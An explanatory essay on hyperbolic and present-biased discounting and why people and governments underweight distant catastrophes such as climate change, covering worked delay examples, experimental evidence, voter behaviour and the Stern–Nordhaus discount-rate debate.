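# Hyperbolic discounting and the underweighting of distant catastrophes

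## How hyperbolic discounting works and why it leads to delay

Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to discount the near future steeply and the far future much more gently. Someone who discounts this way may take a small reward today over a larger one in six months, but choose to wait for the larger one when both are a year further off. Psychologists first described the pattern in animals in the 1960s and 1970s. Economists later used it to explain why people save too little and put off unpleasant work. Many writers have since applied it to public policy, especially climate change, where the costs of prevention are immediate and most of the benefits come decades or centuries later. Some also apply it to the risk of human extinction.

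A hyperbolic curve gives the far future more weight than the ordinary exponential curve that starts at the same rate. So although people do seem to care too little about distant harm, it is not obvious what hyperbolic discounting explains about their response to distant catastrophes, or whether it explains why distance would make them care less at all.

### Three discount functions

To discount a future outcome is to count it for less than the same outcome today. A discount function gives the weight an outcome has today, depending on how far off it is. If a pleasure three years away has a weight of 0.8, the person values it as much as four-fifths of that pleasure now. The discount rate is how fast the weight falls, usually in per cent a year. Both apply to well-being, not cash. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) puts this first among the lessons of the field, because anyone who can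 save or borrow can change when a payment happens without changing when they enjoy what it buys.

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which the rate is the same at every delay and an outcome t years away has the weight e^(−rt). Over long periods, compounding greatly reduces an outcome's value. Carson and Roth Tran (2009), in *Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions*, calculate that ten trillion dollars 200 years from now is worth about 1.35 trillion today at a rate of 1 per cent, 454 million at 5 per cent, and 8 million at 7 per cent. An exponential discounter can thus be extremely impatient, but never reverses a plan merely because time has passed. Moving two outcomes further off by the same amount multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ranking cannot change.

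The hyperbolic discount function is 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. Its discount rate is k/(1 + kt). If k is 5 per cent a year, the rate is 5 per cent at zero delay, 2.5 per cent for outcomes twenty years away and 0.8 per cent for outcomes a century away.

This falling rate makes preferences reverse. Suppose someone with a k of 0.25 a month must choose between $50 now and $100 in six months, and will enjoy the money on the day it arrives. The $100 is worth 100/2.5 = $40 today, so they take the $50. If both payments are moved three months further off, the $50 is worth 50/1.75, or $28.57, and the $100 is worth 100/3.25, or $30.77. They now prefer to wait, and will do so until the $50 is only two months away. An exponential discounter who also valued the $100 at $40 would reduce both values by the same 37 per cent for the extra three months, and would still choose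 the $50. The amounts come from questions that the psychiatrist George Ainslie and a colleague put to people in the early 1980s. A substantial number chose the $50 when it was immediate and the $100 when both payments were three months later.

Economists mostly use a simplified version called quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ (beta–delta) discounting, with weights of 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. All future outcomes are discounted once by β, and then by δ for each period of delay. A β below 1 represents present bias. In the lecture *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, Laibson (2018) gives the example of exercise that costs 6 units of well-being on the day and brings 8 later, for a person with β = ½ and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, while exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so the person plans to exercise tomorrow. The next day, exercising immediately is again worth −2, and the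 person puts it off again.

Economists call this time inconsistency. It arises when discount rates depend on how far away a date is, not merely when they vary over time. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter at a rate of 10 per cent for the years to 2015 and 5 per cent for the ten years after, since he expects her impatience to change. He will keep to that plan because the rates are attached to calendar years. If the high rate instead always applied to "the next seven years", counted from the present, the steep part of the curve would move forward with time and the plan would become inconsistent.

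This theory drew on several fields. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, noted that people's preferences change over time even when they have learned nothing new, and he drew a discount curve that falls fast for short delays and then flattens. Ainslie ran experiments in which pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or wait a few seconds for more. Most pecked the key, but a minority learned to peck another key beforehand, which kept the tempting one from becoming available. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, then set out a general theory of impulsiveness that drew on Strotz and on a much older literature about weakness of will.

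The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had meanwhile used the β–δ weights in a 1968 study of national saving. They modelled a line of generations, each of which favours itself over all its descendants. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson (1997) applied their formula to the conflict between one person's present and future selves, and called the formula quasi-hyperbolic.

### What the curves imply about distance

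The weights below are calculated from the three formulas, with r and k both set at 5 per cent a year. The β–δ column uses a β of 0.75 and the same long-run rate.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | β–δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 91% | 68% |
| 10 years | 61% | 67% | 45% |
| 30 years | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 200 years | 0.005% | 9% | 0.003% |

With these functions, hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to harm in the distant future than exponential discounting does. Harm a century away keeps 17 per cent of its weight under the hyperbolic function and 0.7 per cent under the exponential, a ratio of about 25. At two centuries the ratio is about 2,000.

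In the β–δ column, present bias reduces the weight of a harm by a quarter, whether the harm is 2 or 200 years away. The difference between the final weights, 68 per cent at 2 years and 0.003 per cent at 200, comes entirely from δ, which an unbiased exponential discounter also applies. Present bias can therefore explain why people are reluctant to pay now, but it cannot by itself explain why they would mind a flood in 2150 less than one in 2050, since both are in the future.

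How much this weakens the popular argument depends on which exponential curve is the benchmark. A curve with the same short-run rate is in one way an odd choice, because nobody has such preferences once the short-run rate is at all noticeable. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a man who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow would, at a constant daily rate, give next year 2.6 per cent of the weight of today, which is absurd. The person in the money example, whose k was 0.25 a month, gives harm a century away a weight of one in 301, or 0.3 per cent. That is astronomically more than an exponential discounter with the same six-month impatience would give it, but less than half of what an exponential discounter at 5 per cent a year gives it, and about a hundredth of what one at 1 per cent does. Beyond roughly 120 years, the hyperbolic discounter gives harm more weight than the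 5 per cent discounter does too, since a hyperbola eventually exceeds every exponential. Rasmusen finds the same crossing in his own example, where the exponential discounter is more patient at year 3 and less patient at year 30, and he concludes that the question of which kind of discounting is more patient is badly formed.

The fairest way to judge a bias is probably to compare a person with the same person without the bias, which here means setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour this "long-run" view as the standard of a person's welfare. By that standard, present bias reduces the weight of every future period by the same fraction.

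The effect of β also depends a good deal on how long "the present" lasts. In his lecture Laibson suggests a β of about two-thirds with a period of one day. If that is right, the costs and benefits of a carbon tax that Parliament votes for today but that starts next January all lie in the future, so β does not affect the comparison between them. If the present is a budget year, β affects how this year's treasury spending compares with later benefits. If it is a generation, as in Phelps and Pollak's model, β gives harm in 200 years less weight than harm in 2, but it then measures how much people care about their descendants rather than how impatient they are. Rasmusen holds that the theory does not depend delicately on the length of the period. He is right about trade-offs between future dates, but the length still determines what counts as the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that thirty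 daily decisions, each with a small bias, can look like enormous impatience to an economist who uses a monthly model.

Researchers also disagree about which of the two non-exponential functions describes people better. O'Donoghue and Rabin think nearly all of the inconsistency in people's choices over time is a bias towards the present, though they admit that few experiments compare the functions directly. Ainslie has argued for returning to the pure hyperbola, partly because of its "relatively high tails", meaning the weight it leaves on remote outcomes. He thinks this weight gives people a motive to bargain with their future selves. The choice matters for distant catastrophes because only the pure hyperbola has a discount rate that keeps falling over the centuries.

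### How the bias leads to delay

A reluctance to pay now is enough to produce endless delay, even in someone who does not discount distance at all. Suppose that a preventive measure costs 10 in the year of the work and later yields 20, less 1 for each year of delay. Let δ be 1, so that nothing loses weight merely by being remote, and let β be 0.75. (What values of β experiments have found is a matter for the next section.)

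An unbiased agent (β = 1) gains 10 by acting in year 0 and 9 by acting in year 1, so it acts in year 0.

Suppose a task costs 10 now and yields 20 later, and the yield falls by 1 for each year of delay. A present-biased agent counts this year's cost in full and everything later at three-quarters. Acting now is worth −10 + 0.75 × 20 = 5, while acting next year is worth 0.75 × (19 − 10) = 6.75. If the agent is naive, meaning that it does not foresee that it will break its plans, it postpones the task for a year, fully intending to do it then. In year 1, acting immediately is worth 4.25 and waiting is worth 6, so it postpones again. The advantage of waiting one more year is always 1.75. By year 10 the yield has shrunk to the cost, so the task is no longer worth doing. The agent never does it, even though it never decided against the task while it was still worth doing.

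A sophisticated agent has the same preferences but foresees what it will do, so it must reason backwards from the end:

- From year 7 on it would not act, because acting is then worth less than nothing (−10 + 0.75 × 13 = −0.25).
- Year 6 is thus the last chance, and the agent would take it, for a gain of 0.5.
- In years 3, 4 and 5 it would leave the job to year 6. Seen from any earlier year, action in year 6 is worth 0.75 × (14 − 10) = 3, while acting at once is worth 2.75 in year 3 and less after that.
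- In year 2 acting at once is worth 3.5. That beats 3, so the agent acts.
- In years 0 and 1 it can count on year 2, which is worth 6 from where it stands, against 5 or 4.25 for acting at once. It waits.

The sophisticated agent therefore acts in year 2. Measured without the bias, its gain is 8 out of a possible 10, and the naive agent's gain is zero.

The example follows one in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), in which someone has four Saturdays to write a report and must miss that week's film to do it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is ½. The unbiased person writes the report in the first week and the sophisticated person writes it in the second, while the naive person puts it off until the fourth and misses the best film. More generally, the paper finds that when costs are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only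 naive people.

The naive film-goer eventually writes the report because the fourth Saturday is the deadline. Climate policy also has immediate costs and late benefits, but there is no date by which a government must act or lose everything. Cutting emissions costs money in the year of the cut, the benefits spread over centuries, and waiting one more year makes the outcome only slightly worse. Each year's government can therefore sincerely prefer that the work begin next year. *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* shows that a planner of this kind, in charge of a renewable resource such as a fishery, may run the stock down to extinction if it is already near the minimum it needs to survive. The planner never foresees this, because the plan is always to consume less later.

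With δ at 1, every figure above would be the same whether the yield of 20 arrived in two years or two hundred, so the model explains postponement without relying on distance. It would explain putting off repairs to a leaking roof equally well. The model also treats a government as a single decision-maker. Real governments face elections, lobbying and the temptation to let other countries pay, any of which could cause targets to be repeatedly postponed even if nobody discounted hyperbolically.

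Foresight prevents delay less reliably than the worked example suggests. The sophisticated agent acts in year 2 only because it can identify a last worthwhile year and count back from it. If that year changes, the date of action may change too. *Now or Never* (Winkler, 2009) models environmental investment by a succession of hyperbolic discounters and finds that in the long run society gets stuck, with everyone wanting more investment and no one investing, whether or not they are aware of their inconsistency. When the reward is immediate, awareness can make things worse. If the film-goer has a free ticket for one of the four films, the naive person holds out until the third week, while the sophisticated one expects to give in later anyway, so gives in at once and sees the worst film. Burning cheap fuel also brings an immediate reward, so a government that expects its successors to burn whatever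 it leaves in the ground has less reason to leave it there.

A commitment device, which makes a plan hard or impossible to abandon, helps more dependably. Strotz's examples included Christmas clubs, which people used for saving despite poor returns, and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months when he could have had it in nine. Laibson adds pension plans and other assets that are hard to sell. In the worked example, the agent in year 0 prefers acting in year 1 (6.75) to acting in year 2 (6) or immediately (5), so it would want a law passed in year 0 that compels the work in year 1. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.75 to have such a law. The naive agent would give up nothing for it but has no reason to object, since it expects to act in year 1 anyway. With either agent, the law shortens the delay to one year. A binding measure that starts later can therefore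 win support from people who would reject the same measure if it started today.

Such a commitment is hard to make binding, because a later parliament can repeal the law when its costs fall due. Carson and Roth Tran suggest investments that a later government cannot easily turn back into money, such as power-plant scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gas. Individuals seldom buy commitment for its own sake. Laibson attributes this to its cost, to the value of staying flexible when circumstances may change, and to people being partly naive and not seeing the need. Flexibility is also valuable in climate policy, because the science and the price of clean technology keep changing, so a government that binds its successors gives up some of that flexibility to get the work done.

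## What experiments and surveys show

### How strong present bias is

In some choices, people show about as much present bias as the naive agent in the worked example, whose β was 0.75, but in others they show far less. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies that estimate β and δ in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. For money, they estimate β at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For non-monetary rewards, they estimate it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and find no sign of selective reporting. Participants show more present bias about work they actually have to do than about money, but less than about rewards such as real consumption.

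A gap in this direction is expected, since people can save or borrow money. The non-monetary figure is therefore probably the better guide to how people weigh well-being, though the monetary one may better fit a treasury deciding when to spend.

The difference between a β of 0.75 and one of 0.94 has a large effect on delay. With δ at 1 as before, a naive agent who can do a job now or next year acts at once only if β is at least C/(C + d), where C is the cost of the job and d is the yield lost by waiting a year. An agent with a β of 0.75 therefore acts now only if waiting would lose at least a third of the cost of the job. With a β of 0.938, the threshold is only about 7 per cent. The loss in the worked example was 10 per cent, so an agent with the monetary β would have done the job in the first year. Because the total yield does not appear in the formula, a measure that would prevent an enormous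 loss is as easy to put off as one that would prevent a modest loss, if a year's delay reduces the yield by the same amount in both cases.

When 13,629 people in 61 countries, both rich and poor, chose between sums of money now and a year later, people in every country discounted the later sums. Discounting was steeper where inflation and inequality were high. The most common anomaly was discounting gains more than losses, which about 40 per cent of participants did.

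### Environmental gains and losses

That asymmetry matters here because a catastrophe is a loss, while most discounting experiments offer people gains. In *Discounting Future Green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) compared gains and losses of money and air quality. In their first study, 65 people imagined a lottery prize and a parking fine. About half also imagined a temporary change in local emissions rules that would improve or worsen the air for three weeks, while the others considered better public transport and a strike by refuse collectors. Participants said how large each outcome would have to be a year later to matter as much to them.

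On average, winning $250 immediately was worth as much as winning about $337 a year later, but losing $250 immediately was only as bad as losing $265 a year later. Air quality followed the same pattern. Twenty-one days of cleaner air now matched about 31 days a year later, while 21 days of dirtier air now matched about 23. The differences between money and air were not statistically significant, though the study had so few people that it could have detected only large ones. A second study, with 118 people from the ten American postal districts with the worst air, again found no significant difference between money and air.

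Depending on the loss, between 25 and 43 per cent of participants in these two studies did not discount it at all, meaning they either did not mind when it came or preferred to get it over with. Earlier researchers had found that a third to a half of people do not discount environmental risks, and had concluded that people are more patient about the environment than about money. Hardisty and Weber suggest that those researchers were comparing environmental losses with monetary gains. Either way, it would be a mistake to discount a future flood at the 35 per cent a year that people apply to a lottery prize.

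Their third study is the most useful for longer delays. Of 146 people, half considered a delay of one year and half a delay of ten. On average, 28 days of dirtier air starting now were as bad as 34 days starting in one year, or 58 days starting in ten. The one-year answers imply a discount rate of 21 per cent a year, and the ten-year answers a rate of about 7.5 per cent. At a constant 21 per cent, it would have taken about 195 days of dirtier air in ten years to match 28 days now. People therefore gave the more distant harm over three times the weight implied by exponential discounting at their one-year rate, as a hyperbolic discounter would. But a β of about 0.87 followed by a constant rate of 6 per cent a year fits the two averages equally well. With only two delays, the study cannot show whether the rate keeps falling, which is what would matter for harm a century away.

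All these scenarios were hypothetical, and Hardisty and Weber made the environmental ones resemble the monetary ones as closely as they could. The dirty air was temporary and affected the person answering. They concede that the results "probably do not reflect discounting of environmental outcomes in the real world", where the damage may last much longer and fall on other people.

Todorova, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested discounting with real waits and real money in *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions*. Their 74 participants, young adults in Vienna, chose repeatedly between one credit immediately and two to ten credits after a wait of 3 to 27 seconds. The credits became money for the participant in half the trials and a donation to a programme that cuts carbon dioxide emissions in the other half. On average, people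 discounted the donations no more steeply than their own earnings. However, about 41 per cent of participants chose to wait in more than 95 per cent of trials, which left little room for a difference to appear.

A hyperbola fitted the choices better than a straight line or a parabola, but the comparison did not include an exponential curve, so it does not favour hyperbolic over exponential discounting. Waiting a few seconds in a laboratory is also not much like waiting decades. The wait inconvenienced the participant and made no real difference to when the donation would do any good. The experiment therefore measures how much tedium people will put up with for the climate, not how they value a benefit that arrives in 2100.

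### Benefits for other people

Under climate policy, people pay for benefits that come later and go largely to someone else. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce this with groups of six in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Each player received €40 and in each of ten rounds could put nothing, €2 or €4 into a "climate account", which paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate protection. Players kept whatever they did not contribute. If the group's contributions reached €120, each player earned a further €45; otherwise, the players had a 90 per cent chance of losing that bonus.

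When players would receive the bonus the next day, 7 of 10 groups reached the target. When they would wait seven weeks, 4 of 11 did, according to *Honour, Shame and Climate Change* (Hauert, 2015), slides by one of the paper's co-authors. (The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives 4 of 10.) When the bonus would instead pay for planting oak trees, none of 11 groups succeeded. Groups contributed an average of €108 with the next-day bonus, €83 with the seven-week delay and €57 with the tree planting.

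Only the seven-week result isolates delay, since the same players receive the same money later. It is also the weaker of the two results, because the difference between 7 of 10 and 4 of 11 could easily be due to chance (P = 0.19).

Spending the bonus on oak trees changes who benefits as well as when. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020) calculate a purely selfish player's incentives in a version played in dollars. If everyone contributes a fair share of $20 and the bonus is paid in cash, each player ends up with $65. If nobody contributes, each keeps $40 and will almost certainly lose the bonus. When the bonus is spent on trees, a player who contributes a fair share ends up with $20, and one who contributes nothing keeps $40. Selfish players would therefore abandon the target even if the trees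 absorbed all their carbon dioxide immediately. To separate generosity from patience, the experimenters would have needed another condition in which the bonus went to strangers right away.

Hurlstone and colleagues ran the game in Western Australia with ten groups in each condition. Nine groups reached the target when the bonus was paid in cash the next day, and two did when it went to trees. In a third condition the bonus also went to trees, but during the game players read three short passages about their own mortality, the helplessness of future generations, and the sacrifices of people who fought in the Second World War. Seven of those ten groups reached the target. The passages did not bring the benefits closer in time, so if fixed discount functions had made the other tree groups fail, it is hard to see why reading the passages should have helped. The groups were few, but the result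 suggests that how much players felt they owed to others mattered a good deal to whether their group reached the target.

An earlier experiment varied delay and social distance separately. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe it, Wade-Benzoni (2008) gave university staff $7 and let them leave some of it, increased by half, to another participant. The recipient was either a colleague or a student at another university, and would take part either the same day or six months later. Staff left less when the recipient would take part later, and also when the recipient was a stranger. Delay therefore seems to reduce generosity, though six months is again short compared with the life of an oak.

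### Voters and disaster spending

Laboratory games don't show whether impatience affects elections. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared American spending on natural disasters with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Doubling relief before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about half a percentage point.

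Present bias could contribute to this, since relief brings visible help now and preparedness brings it later, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a β of 0.75, a voter who knew that a dollar of preparedness avoids $15 of damage would still value that benefit at $11.25 and think the dollar well spent. The voter might want the spending to start next year, but would still care whether it happened.

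It is also far from clear that voters knew there was a choice between relief and preparedness. County election returns show how people voted but not why or what they knew. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a strengthened levee attracts little attention, especially if it prevents a flood.

In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69 per cent wanted the government to put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. The questions on spending included a warning that higher spending might mean higher taxes. Prevention kept its lead after respondents had considered arguments for both sides, and majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred it. Gilens and colleagues conclude that voters would reward prevention if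 they heard about it, and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

These answers do not rule out present bias, though. Someone who favours prevention in a survey pays nothing that day, so β does not affect the answer. The person who always plans to start exercising tomorrow would also tell an interviewer that exercise is a priority. Real votes are better evidence, and Gilens and colleagues found that American ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. But taxpayers may not pay for these measures until later, in which case present-biased voters could support them too.

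Other surveys find that people prefer policies that pay off sooner, but not overwhelmingly. In a Finnish survey experiment in 2019, 830 people each made seven choices between pairs of policy proposals whose costs, certainty and other features varied at random. The benefits would arrive within two years, in five to ten years, or in twenty to thirty. Respondents showed some preference for early and secure benefits, but the results did not support the idea that the public is fundamentally short-sighted. More educated respondents were more willing to accept delayed benefits.

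### Doubt, free-riding and opposition

People may also prefer early benefits because they doubt that later ones will arrive. In American survey experiments, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that respondents clearly preferred policies that pay off soon but were not "radically" short-sighted. Much of the preference came from a belief that politicians would not keep long-term promises.

Doubt of this kind can produce the same choices as present bias. Suppose a voter thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the government will never deliver a promised benefit, whatever its date. The voter will multiply every future benefit by 0.75 and count immediate ones in full, just as someone with a β of 0.75 does. If the voter instead thought the chance of delivery fell by the same proportion with each year of delay, the doubt would act like a higher constant discount rate. Researchers therefore cannot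 distinguish doubt from impatience by observing a single choice between now and later.

In later experiments, Jacobs and Matthews varied whether local government, the federal government or the military would carry out a policy. Respondents supported long-term investments more when they trusted the institution in charge, and also when the rules stopped politicians from spending the money on something else. Impatience alone would not produce either result, because neither change makes the benefit arrive sooner. The spending rule is a commitment device, and it won support by making the promised benefit more believable.

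It is less certain how far distrust explains short-sightedness in general. In the Finnish experiment, people with little trust in politics were no more put off by delay than anyone else. The Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not see the risk of corruption or waste as an especially good reason to prefer relief. The distrust that Jacobs and Matthews found may depend on the country and the kind of policy. For voters who do have such doubts, the remedy is a more credible government rather than lectures about patience.

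For climate change, free-riding is probably a larger obstacle than either doubt or present bias. A country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefits with the whole world. Suppose a cut costs 10 and produces benefits worth 20 worldwide, of which the country making it receives a tenth. A self-interested government counts the benefit as 2, so it will not make the cut even if it is perfectly patient. Present bias with a β of 0.75 would reduce the full benefit of 20 only to 15, which still exceeds the cost.

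In experiments, cooperation can fail even when rewards are not appreciably delayed. In an ordinary public goods game that Hauert describes, six players contribute to a common pool, the experimenter doubles it, and everyone takes an equal share. Each dollar returns only 33 cents to the person who gave it, and contributions decline from round to round. Telling players that the group would learn who had given most, or least, raised contributions by about half. In the climate game, three of the ten groups offered a next-day bonus still missed the target. Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, notes that her players were anonymous and could neither punish nor reward one another, so real groups might do better.

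Milinski and Innocenti tested whether people cooperate more once damage arrives, using another climate game for groups of six, described in the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*. Repeated climate damage during the game did not reliably strengthen cooperation, as some players held back and left others to make up the difference. If distance were the main obstacle, the damage should have led people to cooperate more. A laboratory loss is milder than a flood, but the result counts against the hope that governments will act together as soon as the harm is no longer remote.

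Some people also oppose climate policy because it would make them worse off. A coal miner who expects to lose a job may care as much as anyone about the year 2100 and still vote against closing the mine. Gilens and colleagues note that opposition to climate proposals can be strong when the personal costs are salient, and that climate is among the most polarised issues in politics. This is one reason to be careful about extending their findings on floods and wildfires to carbon taxes. Industries that would lose are often better organised than the public that would gain, and can block a measure that most voters support.

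Few studies have tried to link an individual's measured discounting to support for climate policy. Todorova and colleagues asked their participants about twelve policies, each described with its downside, such as protecting more forest at the expense of farmland. People who were less willing to wait for the environment than for themselves supported these policies slightly less (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.26 for physical effort, measured by how hard people would squeeze a handgrip. Both figures use the difference between what a person would do for the climate and for their own financial gain. This largely removes the effect of general impatience, so the difference is closer to a measure of how much they care about the climate. More liberal participants were also willing to do relatively more for the environment, with correlations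 of 0.22 for waiting and 0.33 for effort.

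## Bias or ethics: the Stern–Nordhaus debate and climate models

Experiments and surveys can show how people discount, but they cannot settle the ethical question of how a government should discount on behalf of people who do not yet exist. Climate economics tends to mix the two questions, because many economists base the rate for public policy on market behaviour. Karp (2004), in *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting*, recounts how Kenneth Arrow and colleagues tried to separate them in 1996. They held that economists should use a market rate, typically above 7 per cent a year, to describe behaviour, and a rate of 3 per cent at most to prescribe policy.

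The choice of discount rate matters far more for climate policy than for most public spending, because a small difference in the rate compounds into a very large difference in present value over a century.

### The Ramsey rule

Most of the argument uses a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning goods and money, whereas the discount functions in earlier sections applied to welfare. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound adds half as much welfare to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it adds a quarter as much. The term ηg discounts future goods because their owners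 will probably be richer. If climate change made future people poorer than us, g would be negative and this term would raise the weight of their losses.

In the 2006 review of climate economics he led for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3 per cent, that gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year. William Nordhaus, the American economist who built the widely used climate-economy model DICE, set ρ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2. With growth of about 2 per cent, his rate is 5.5 per cent. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,100 at Nordhaus's.

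The pure rate, ρ, explains the smaller part of this sixtyfold gap, although accounts of the dispute often focus on it. If Stern had used Nordhaus's ρ and kept everything else, his total rate would have been 2.8 per cent and he would have valued the damage at about $61,000, a quarter of his original figure. The remaining factor of 15 comes from η and the growth forecast. A high η reflects a strong dislike of inequality, so it is hard to dismiss as indifference to others. Someone who thinks a pound matters much more to the poor than to the rich has a reason to ask less of the present generation, provided that later generations will be richer.

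### Impartiality and observed returns

Stern sets ρ low because he holds that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, so a government may not discount it for its date alone. His 0.1 per cent represents the yearly chance that humanity will not survive, which comes to almost 10 per cent over a century. Ramsey took the same view in 1928, calling pure discounting "ethically indefensible". But he also wrote, "My picture of the world is drawn in perspective", and applied the perspective to time as well as space. *Time perspective and climate change policy* (Karp and Tsur, 2008) uses this passage as its epigraph. The two remarks are compatible, because a person may care less about remote people and still think that a government should not.

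Nordhaus wants the parameters to fit the saving and the returns on capital that economists observe. He argues that an analyst should not replace the public's preferences with his own, and he also points to opportunity cost. At Stern's rate, it is worth spending $247,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century. The same sum invested at 5.5 per cent would grow to about $60 million over that time, so future people would apparently be better off with the investment.

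That argument is sound if someone leaves the money invested for a hundred years and if money can replace what climate change destroys, but neither is certain. Market returns also reflect how living people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, and people who will live in 2125 can't take part in today's markets.

The best-known objection to Stern is that his values would require people to save an implausibly large share of their income. The economist Partha Dasgupta illustrated this with a simple economy in which all growth comes from saving at a fixed return r. If people save a share s of their income, the economy grows at s × r. The Ramsey rule makes the best growth rate (r − ρ)/η, so the best share to save is (r − ρ)/(ηr). With a return of 4 per cent, Stern's values imply saving 97.5 per cent of income, and Nordhaus's imply 31 per cent. Raising η to 2 while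 leaving ρ at 0.1 per cent lowers Stern's figure to 49 per cent, whereas raising ρ to 1.5 per cent while leaving η at 1 lowers it only to 62.5 per cent. The objection is therefore stronger against Stern's η than against the impartiality behind his low ρ.

The force of this objection also depends on the model. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's values imply about twice the saving seen in real economies. In *Carbon prices for the next thousand years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2013) find that saving rises only from 25 to 30 per cent of output. Capital earns about 30 per cent of output in their model, which limits how much is worth saving. They note that a larger capital share would again produce unrealistic saving. Stern's defenders can reply that people may save too little, so their actual saving does not show how much they should save. But anyone who uses his values to justify a carbon tax ought to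 accept what they imply for pensions and public investment too.

Stern and Nordhaus both use a constant pure rate of time preference. In the β–δ notation, they both set β at 1 and disagree about δ, so neither position shows present bias. A government that followed Nordhaus would do little about damage in 2125, but it would not tend to make a plan and then put it off.

### Why official rates may fall with the horizon

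Some governments use lower rates for more distant effects, which looks like hyperbolic discounting. The usual reason is uncertainty about the right rate, an argument that owes most to the American economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose a government thinks Stern's 1.4 per cent and Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be the right constant rate. It should average the weights that the two rates give to an outcome. The last column below shows how fast that average falls at each delay.

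| Delay | Weight at 1.4% | Weight at 5.5% | Average weight | Discount rate of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.45% |
| 10 years | 87% | 58% | 72% | 3.0% |
| 30 years | 66% | 19% | 42% | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 25% | 0.4% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 200 years | 6% | 0.002% | 3% | 1.4% |

The effective discount rate starts at the average of the two rates and falls toward the lower one. After a century, the high rate discounts damage almost to nothing, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the possibility that the low rate is right. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $125,000 today under this method. A government that averaged the rates instead, and used 3.45 per cent throughout, would value it at $32,000.

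A continuous spread of possible rates can produce an exact hyperbola. Weitzman assumed a gamma distribution, which has a long right-hand tail. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the discount rate at delay t is μ/(1 + tσ²/μ). When σ equals μ, this becomes μ/(1 + μt), the rate of the simple hyperbolic function with μ in place of k.

None of this requires anyone to favour the present. Each possible rate is constant, and the government learns over time which one was right. If it then changes course, it does so because of what it has learned, which is not time inconsistency. But the two rates might instead stand for moral views that never converge, with each new government averaging them afresh. The rate for the coming year would then always be 3.45 per cent, and governments would be time-inconsistent, abandoning their predecessors' plans.

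Weitzman's evidence allows either reading. He asked 2,160 economists what discount rate they would use for long-lived environmental projects. From their answers he derived a schedule of 4 per cent for the first five years, 3 per cent up to year 25, 2 per cent up to year 75, 1 per cent up to year 300 and near zero after that. The spread among the answers must have come partly from uncertainty about future returns and partly from disagreement about ethics.

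The way economists average people's time preferences can greatly change the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) estimated time preferences for 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated the social cost of carbon implied by each person's preferences. The average of those costs was six times the cost implied by average preferences, and in some variants 200 times. Patient people cause this gap because their preferences imply enormous costs, while the cost implied by an impatient person's preferences can fall no lower than zero.

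### Governments that cannot bind their successors

Other economists have built hyperbolic preferences into climate models. They usually treat policy as a game in which each government chooses its best action, knowing that its successors will discount in the same way from their own dates and set their own policies. As in Phelps and Pollak's model, "the present" normally lasts a decade or a generation, and Gerlagh and Liski say explicitly that their model is not about self-control.

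Hyperbolic discounting implies much stronger climate policy in some models, but slightly weaker policy or almost no change in others. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the comparisons hold different things fixed.

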